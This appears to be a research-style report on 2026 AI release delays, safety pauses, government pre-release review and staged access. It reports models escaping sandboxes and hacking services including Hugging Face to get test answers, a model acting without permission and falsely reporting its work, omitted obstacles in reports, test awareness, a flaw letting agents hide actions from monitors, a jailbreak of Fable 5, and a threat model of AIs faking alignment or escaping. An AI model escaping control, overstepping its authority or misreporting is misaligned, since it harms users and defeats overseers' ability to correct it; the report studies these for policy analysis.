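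OpenAI has since begun giving outside assessors longer access. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, and that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they don't add four months to any particular launch. thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

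### The August pause and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was not involved. But on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it told the White House it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

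OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. Work on customer products continued. The pause covered some of Astra's training, and OpenAI later explained that it had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for more than two weeks.

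The new safeguards took a lot of engineering. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes programs that now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, or they have to pause the activity. These safeguards add about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever OpenAI monitors, so they can also worsen a shortage of capacity.

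Ordinary customers could use Astra from 4 September, 28 days after OpenAI announced the delay. The earlier table of release dates shows only one day of that wait because it measures from the preview on 3 September.

In a February 2026 revision of its framework, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control. That August, it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later Anthropic delayed its own pretraining, so a company's statement that it has no need to pause is a poor guide to what it will do a few months later.

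### The September pause

OpenAI's second pause began after an incident on 20 September. A research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

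OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with much of their internal use. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It has also built a system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reported.

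Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. Earlier in 2026, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

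It is hard to say how much either pause delayed later models. An 11-day halt in training could delay a launch by less than 11 days if researchers spend the time on data and tests, or by more if engineers have to move each job to a safer environment before restarting it. In August, a significant number of jobs still had to be moved after the two weeks had ended.

### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

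OpenAI announced on 28 September, during the second pause, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model had failed alignment tests. OpenAI said it was not the model that had reached the internet.

OpenAI had been trying to fix what it called laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that wasn't safe. It also gave false accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on communicating its actions. These faults are worse together because a user who gets a false report can't easily tell that the model has overstepped.

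News outlets disagreed about whether this was a delay or a cancellation. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying the model, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release it. Mint called it a pause in its headline but described scrapped plans in the article.

GPT-6.1 Astra never shipped, so its release is better described as cancelled. On 18 November, a day after its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale, OpenAI still cited it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as a model it had held back. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, but compares Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, with GPT-6.1 Sol. This suggests that OpenAI skipped version 6.1 only for Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), a Japanese report on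 the launch, also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the successor to September's model.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation and 17 to 47 days after the original October release would have been. It was probably a retrained model related to the cancelled one. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. The company therefore didn't have to repeat the pretraining, which helps to explain the short wait.

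It is less clear whether OpenAI fully corrected the faults. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its scores harder to trust.

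OpenAI seems to have required only that the new model be roughly as well behaved as the one already on sale. That is a reasonable way to check whether a replacement makes things worse, but it depends on the older model being acceptable. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to suspect it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

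Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. The company gave up a launch just before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A rival that is further behind has more to gain from releasing a model despite the same test result.

### OpenAI's new release reviews

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. The evidence can include a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee may review the decision. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

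The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. A developer could offset some of the delay by finding faults earlier. For example, if it finds that a model is deceptive when testing it before internal use, engineers can start retraining the model before anyone has planned a launch. The public would then see fewer cancellations like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, even if models took just as long to release.

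A hold of this kind has no natural end date. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that slowing AI development should mean giving a lab enough time to meet a safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay. Her rule makes sense for safety, but it makes release dates harder to forecast, because outsiders who don't know the test scores can't tell how much more training a model needs.

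### Earlier holds

In June 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. He attributed the delay to an "unexpected and quite amazing" research result and said to expect the model later in the summer, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI delays the release of new open model until later this summer*. On 12 July, days before the new launch date, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He gave no new date, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*.

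Caution makes particular sense for an open-weight release because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can quickly change the model behind ChatGPT if it finds a fault. According to Samaa TV, Aidan Clark, who led the work on OpenAI's open-weight model, called its abilities "phenomenal" and said the company needed more time because its standard for an open model was high.

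OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025. That was 36 days after the original target of the end of June, but safety testing accounts for only about the last three weeks of the delay. Altman gave two different reasons for what customers experienced as a single delay. The earlier count of slips excludes the model because it was not near the top of OpenAI's range.

Anthropic's hold on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 was much shorter. Shortly before launch, members of the safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. He was about to close a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own models, but he told the team to take the time it needed. Infobae, an Argentine news site that summarised Bloomberg's account, reported that after almost a week of tests the team concluded the model was less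 dangerous than feared. Anthropic released it slightly late.

If the tests had produced the opposite result, Anthropic's framework would have required filters to block dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights. Until these were ready, the company could have deliberately weakened the model or postponed the release further. Instead, the launch looked ordinary to the public, and its lag in the table of release dates is zero.

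Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude for much longer, roughly six months in 2022, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The company was unsure how safe the new technology was and didn't want to start a race. He thought the decision had "real commercial consequences".

| Model | Hold began | Hold ended | Length |
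|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | 2022 | 2023 | about 6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2025 | about a week |
| gpt-oss (safety hold only) | 12 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 24 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 28 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | replaced on 17 November 2026 | 50 days |

The median hold is 28 days. Anthropic's hold of about four months on Claude Mythos would be the second longest if added. The median for all safety holds is probably shorter, because outsiders seldom hear about delays of a few days to unannounced models.

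### The case against delaying only the public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes essay from about June 2026, argues that holds like these can make the world less safe. The essay comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The author holds this view tentatively and expects that it could change. The argument concerns two dangers: an AI that pursues goals no human has, and an AI that helps a small group seize power.

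1. A developer gives a new AI to its own staff, who use it for AI research. Over time, it does more of this work by itself and builds a more capable successor.
2. The AI that does the research can shape the successor's goals. If it is misaligned, or loyal to a few people, the successor may be too.
3. The catastrophe might happen only after the successor's public release, but by then it would be very hard to prevent. A highly capable AI could pass safety tests by pretending to be aligned, outmanoeuvre its opponents inside the company, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release it.
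4. The best time to intervene is therefore before or during internal use. A hold on public release leaves that stage untouched.
5. Meanwhile, the hold keeps outsiders on older models. Governments and the public have less idea of what is coming, independent safety researchers can't study the best systems, and power becomes more concentrated in the company.

The author concludes that a developer shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, the author would reverse the usual order and release a model to the public before using it for research in-house. A preview for selected partners would provide only some of the benefits of a public release, since most people wouldn't see what the model can do.

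The incidents of July 2026 support the claim that internal use is dangerous in itself. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* noted that neither of the two cases OpenAI disclosed that month involved a publicly available version. In one, an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them. Most of the argument depends on the much less certain claim that a misaligned AI would pass its goals to a successor, which these cases don't show.

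One reply is that public release also gives the model to people who want to do harm. The author accepts that holding back the first models that could help cause a catastrophe would probably reduce misuse in the short term, but thinks the effect is unclear over the next one to five years and probably harmful after that. Gradual releases let society learn what can go wrong while the stakes are lower. The case for holding models back may also depend on the type of attack. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous requests about biology without hindering many defenders.

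A related reply is that a hold gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do, as long as security teams always have better models than the public. The essay concedes that this might be the best strategy against misuse for some years. But the developer would have to resist commercial pressure to close the gap, and a sudden jump in the public models would catch society unprepared. A hold also gives early access only to the defenders the developer chooses. A hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to be among them, though it may benefit from repairs others make to the software it uses.

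OpenAI avoided part of this choice with Astra by restricting dangerous cybersecurity work for most people and giving vetted specialists fewer refusals. This seems better than a complete hold when the danger comes from one ability that the company can restrict separately. A narrower release wouldn't have helped with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults could appear in any long task.

The author thinks the biggest downside of public release may be that it speeds up rivals' research, which brings dangerous AI sooner and shrinks the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this, and mentions safeguards that block people from using a model for frontier AI research. The size of the downside depends on how far apart the companies are. In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had public models of nearly equal ability, so neither would have gained much from the other's, but a developer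 a year behind would have gained far more.

The author thinks it very possible that a hold on release could also lead a company to restrain internal use later. OpenAI's record partly fits this. It delayed a release and paused some training in August, suspended internal use of its frontier models in September, and by November required a safety review before staff could use a new one. But these steps also followed two escapes, which may have been the real cause.

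The September pause is the kind of measure the essay recommends, because it stopped OpenAI's researchers as well as its customers. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether staff kept using the model. If they did, the harm from a wider gap was probably small, since 50 days of progress at the usual rate is about 1.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The essay's argument is stronger against holds of many months, such as the Mythos hold that prompted it.

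The essay also barely covers harms short of a catastrophe. An agent that exceeds its authority and misreports what it did can delete a customer's files or break into another firm's systems, and a public release would multiply the number of such agents by thousands. OpenAI therefore had good reason to keep GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, even if its own staff continued to use it under close monitoring.

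## Government review before release

No US federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. But on 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models, and later that month his administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 just as the company was about to open it to everyone. The voluntary review can last up to 30 days, but the request to OpenAI had no published end date.

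### The June order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build classified tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with the developers.

A "covered frontier model" is one that reaches a threshold on those tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The tests are secret, so outsiders can't tell from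 a model's published scores whether it is covered.

The framework lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Developers can decline to do any of this. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

That promise limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give government departments. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of these powers, export controls, to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. The government may therefore have other ways to stop a developer that declines a voluntary review.

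It is less clear who does the testing. Axios' *AI+ Government* pointed out that the order doesn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that had tested models since the Biden administration. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 anyway. By November the office had been renamed CAISSI but had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. An office that small could become a bottleneck if two or three developers submitted models in the same month, unless the NSA took over most of the work.

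### What the 30 days run up to

The order allows the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers plan to release them to "other trusted partners", wording that implies the government is the first such partner. The period therefore ends when a limited preview begins, and general availability may come later. Many news reports wrongly counted the 30 days to the public launch, including CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

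If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and the government uses all 30 days, partners can have it from 31 March. If the partner preview then lasts two weeks, ordinary customers get the model on 14 April, 44 days after the government did. A reader of the CNN story would have expected customers to get it on 31 March, but that would happen only if the developer skipped the preview.

The order doesn't limit how long the preview can last. OpenAI's two previews in 2026 lasted 13 days for GPT-5.6 and one day for GPT-6 Astra.

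The order gives the government up to 30 days for this stage. The limit was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

### GPT-5.6, day by day

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before the framework existed, so both sides were improvising. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been showing the model to the government for about a month, including at Altman's White House meetings in early June. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the launch, but it didn't expect officials to approve each customer or limit the first group to about 20 companies.

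The request became public on 25 June. A single source told Axios that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

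OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first, and The Decoder reported that this was done customer by customer. OpenAI put it more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Both descriptions may be accurate, since officials who receive a list of names can object to some of them.

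In the same announcement, OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent. It argued that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems, and should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI agreed this time because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while the administration developed a repeatable process for later models.

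From 27 June to 6 July, CAISI tested the model further, and company and government officials met. According to Fortune (2026), Altman later said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, but he didn't describe them. OpenAI may therefore have spent some of the wait changing the product or its safeguards, which would make the delay partly a safety hold of the kind OpenAI has since imposed on itself.

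On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). The White House denied that OpenAI needed permission or had received any. Late that night, OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday and began expanding the preview worldwide.

On 9 July, OpenAI made all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) generally available (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

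| Interval | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay against OpenAI's own plan | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |
| Government's first look to partner preview | late May | 26 June | about 30 |
| Government's first look to general availability | late May | 9 July | about 43 |

The public release came 13 days later than OpenAI had planned. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, described the launch as coming "weeks" after the postponement, but the gap was just under two weeks.

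Comparing the 13 days with the order's 30-day limit is slightly misleading, because the 13 days came after the stage that the order limits. The government had known about GPT-5.6 for roughly a month before partners got it, about as long as the order would later have allowed. Some of that month consisted of briefings, and it isn't clear how long testers had the model itself. OpenAI acted as though 30 days of contact with officials would be enough for a public launch, but the launch took another 13 days.

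### From the August framework to the September accord

Officials finished the framework by 3 August and went through it with selected companies at the White House the next day. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public didn't know about it, such as which models it covers.

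Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. In an account also headed *Scoop* (2026), Axios reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. It excludes open-weight models. As Nolan noted, this leaves out most of the leading Chinese models, even though officials in Washington are particularly worried about them.

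Two of the reported details affect how long a launch takes. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a developer can't easily get an unfinished version reviewed early. During the 30 days, the developer also has to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. If that applies strictly, engineers can't do much post-training on the submitted version while they wait.

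Companies that officials didn't brief may not opt in to the framework because they don't know enough about it, people in the industry told Semafor.

On 29 September Trump signed a separate accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

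1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of these steps gives the government a model to test or sets a waiting period before release. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open whether the steps should later become law. A board committee could still delay a launch if an auditor found a serious fault, but the companies' own safety reviews could already delay one.

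After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies that signed the accord would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines apply to the companies' organisation and don't restrict releases, so a developer that misses the auditor deadline can still launch a model in January.

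### State and European law

State and European laws are binding, but most of their duties can run alongside development.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not require an official to approve the framework or the report before the launch.

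California's law could stop a release indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a highly capable model without sufficient safeguards, so doing so could be illegal in California. But OpenAI can change that rule, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's and dropped the ban, so it won't delay launches in early 2027.

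The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise not to go ahead if they judge the remaining risk unacceptable.

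Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can stop a release, but only in the EU. An American company facing European objections could launch at home first, and the model would still reach general availability on time.

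| Duty or power | Source | When it applies | Can it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | SB 53; RAISE Act from 2027 | before any particular launch | no |
| Publish a report on the new model | SB 53 | by launch day | only if the report is late |
| Notify the Commission | EU AI Act | within two weeks of knowing | no |
| Follow the company's own framework | SB 53 | when deciding to release | yes, if the framework forbids release |
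| Test the model and reduce systemic risk | EU AI Act | before and after release in the EU | yes, in the EU |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | EU AI Act | at the Commission's request | yes, in the EU |
| Submit a model for federal review | June order | before the partner preview | no, it is voluntary |
| Limit foreign access | US export controls | at any time | yes, in practice |

The last row matters most for forecasting an American release date. The state laws mainly require documents that a well-organised company can prepare while it tests the model.

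### The argument over who decides

The administration justifies review before release on cybersecurity grounds. CBS News explained in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that a model that finds long-overlooked software flaws can help whoever gets it first. Defenders who get it first can repair the flaws before attackers learn of them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure among the order's aims, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

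This is a good argument for a head start, but it applied poorly to GPT-5.6. About 20 companies had the model at first, and few of them can have been rural hospitals. OpenAI also judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. If that was right, holding it back hurt defenders more than it hurt attackers. But officials had reason to check the claim, since OpenAI had an obvious interest in it.

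OpenAI accepted government testing. Altman said of it, "I think that's good", provided the process was understandable. The company objected to officials deciding which customers could have the model. CAISI is equipped to test a model's abilities, but choosing customers also decides which businesses get a better tool than their competitors, and the government had published no criteria for that choice.

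The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, takes this worry furthest. It argues that under secret rules, an administration could give one political party early access and not the other, or hold back one company's model while its rival's went on sale. It presents both abuses as hypothetical. It also concedes that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It proposes a law that would allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review.

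Critics on the right also object to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had created involuntary pre-approval while calling it voluntary, and that the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI had proved it. That description fits June better than the autumn. The holds that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between August and November were based on their own safety tests and safeguards, and both companies put new frontier models on sale in November. But a developer that expects export controls if it refuses review may submit its model quietly, and the public would see only an ordinary launch.

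Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that unclear rules help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warned that limits on release and export could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. The 13 days themselves can't have done much harm, because at the usual rate of progress the frontier advances about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time.

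The more serious harm is that access to American models becomes less reliable. A bank in Singapore that has lost access to an American model once, or waited for a launch with no known date, has a reason to keep a Chinese model that it can run on its own machines. Clear rules would reduce that harm even if the review took longer. The exclusion of open models adds to the advantage of those Chinese models, which face no comparable check.

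Amodei, by contrast, wants regulators to have the legal power to block unsafe models. His position partly overlaps with OpenAI's. In August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked for a national framework with "defined criteria, timelines", and a law could set both. Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could also refuse a release, so a model that failed review might have no release date.

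The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours legislation, because the next administration can undo an executive measure as easily as this one made it. Most of these critics accept that the state should be able to delay some models. They disagree more about whether an intelligence or civilian agency should decide, and how much of the process should be public. Representative Lori Trahan, for example, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, wants a civilian agency to decide in the open.

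### Fixed periods and open-ended requests

A developer can plan for a review of known length by submitting the model early. If R is the length of the review in days and L is the number of days between submission and the date when partners would otherwise have got the model, then

added delay = R − L, or zero if L is greater than R

| Submitted before the planned preview (L) | Length of review (R) | Added delay |
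|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 0 |
| 20 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| 5 days | 30 days | 25 days |

Officials prefer nearly finished models, which pushes developers towards the bottom row, but the delay is still predictable. If a developer is reliably reported to have handed over a model on 4 January 2027, and the government uses its full 30 days, the preview can begin on 3 February. If the preview then lasts one to 13 days, as OpenAI's two did, general availability would fall between 4 and 16 February. A careful forecaster would widen that range on both sides, because it is based on only two previews and the government could finish early.

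The same formula fails for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had dealt with the government for about 30 days before the planned launch, so the formula gives no added delay, but the public waited another 13 days. The request came in addition to the earlier contact and would end only when officials had no remaining concerns, so OpenAI probably could not honestly have been more precise than "in the coming weeks."

The best starting point for estimating how long a request like the one for GPT-5.6 will last is the length of similar cases. There are only two, the GPT-5.6 request itself and the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which lasted 19 days. Both ended in under three weeks, but they happened in the same month under the same officials, and a case involving a model with a more dangerous ability could take much longer. News of the outcome also comes late. The first report that officials had cleared GPT-5.6 appeared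 two days before the launch, so until then forecasters had little reason to favour any particular day.

A mandatory review could be easier to forecast than a voluntary one. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give covered models to the NSA before their first release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could take another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, a protection OpenAI didn't have in June.

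The bill could delay a release indefinitely, because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations first. Retraining a model, for example, could take longer than the review itself. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

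## Staged access by customer and by country

A single model can have several release dates. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later Anthropic switched both off. Large companies got Mythos 5 inside a code-scanning tool in August, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had it by September.

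The general availability date applies only to ordinary customers in the home market. How long everyone else waits depends on what they pay, their occupation, their location and sometimes their citizenship.

### Plans, channels and vetted professionals

The most familiar way to stage access is by price. GPT-4.5, for example, reached OpenAI's $200 subscribers six days before its $20 subscribers. Access can also depend on the sales channel. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, customers could use it immediately in Anthropic's own apps and API, but Anthropic promised those who bought Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud only that they would get access "as quickly as possible" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, and after that they needed usage credits.

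A misuse classifier that blocks thieves also blocks security professionals, because a tester hired by a bank to break into its network asks a model for much the same help as a thief would. Developers have therefore started to vet people and give approved users a less restricted model.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme with a published flaw in a popular web framework. For ordinary users, GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw. For vetted users, it writes a working demonstration but won't run it against a live website. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will run the demonstration against a live site. OpenAI opened that version to selected defenders of critical infrastructure on 7 May 2026, two weeks after ordinary customers got GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not expect it to be much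 more capable than GPT-5.5, because the company had mainly trained it to refuse less.

Anthropic reversed this order with Mythos, giving it to vetted users and keeping it from the public. Its Cyber Verification Program at first only loosened the safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet, two less capable lines of models. In August the company said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos-class access would follow. On the same day, 73 days after the release of Mythos 5, it let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with the model. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model instructions, which makes it much harder to misuse.

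By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through this programme or a similar one for the life sciences, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Everyone else could use Fable 5.2, but when its classifiers block a request, another model answers instead: the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A penetration tester who pays for Fable 5.2 but lacks approval therefore still gets much of the work from an older model. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so access to particular abilities can widen without a change to the model's official release date.

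### The export control order of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's other models stayed available and that some early users of Claude Mythos Preview, including Cisco, kept access to that older version.

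Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers were also concerned about jailbreaks.

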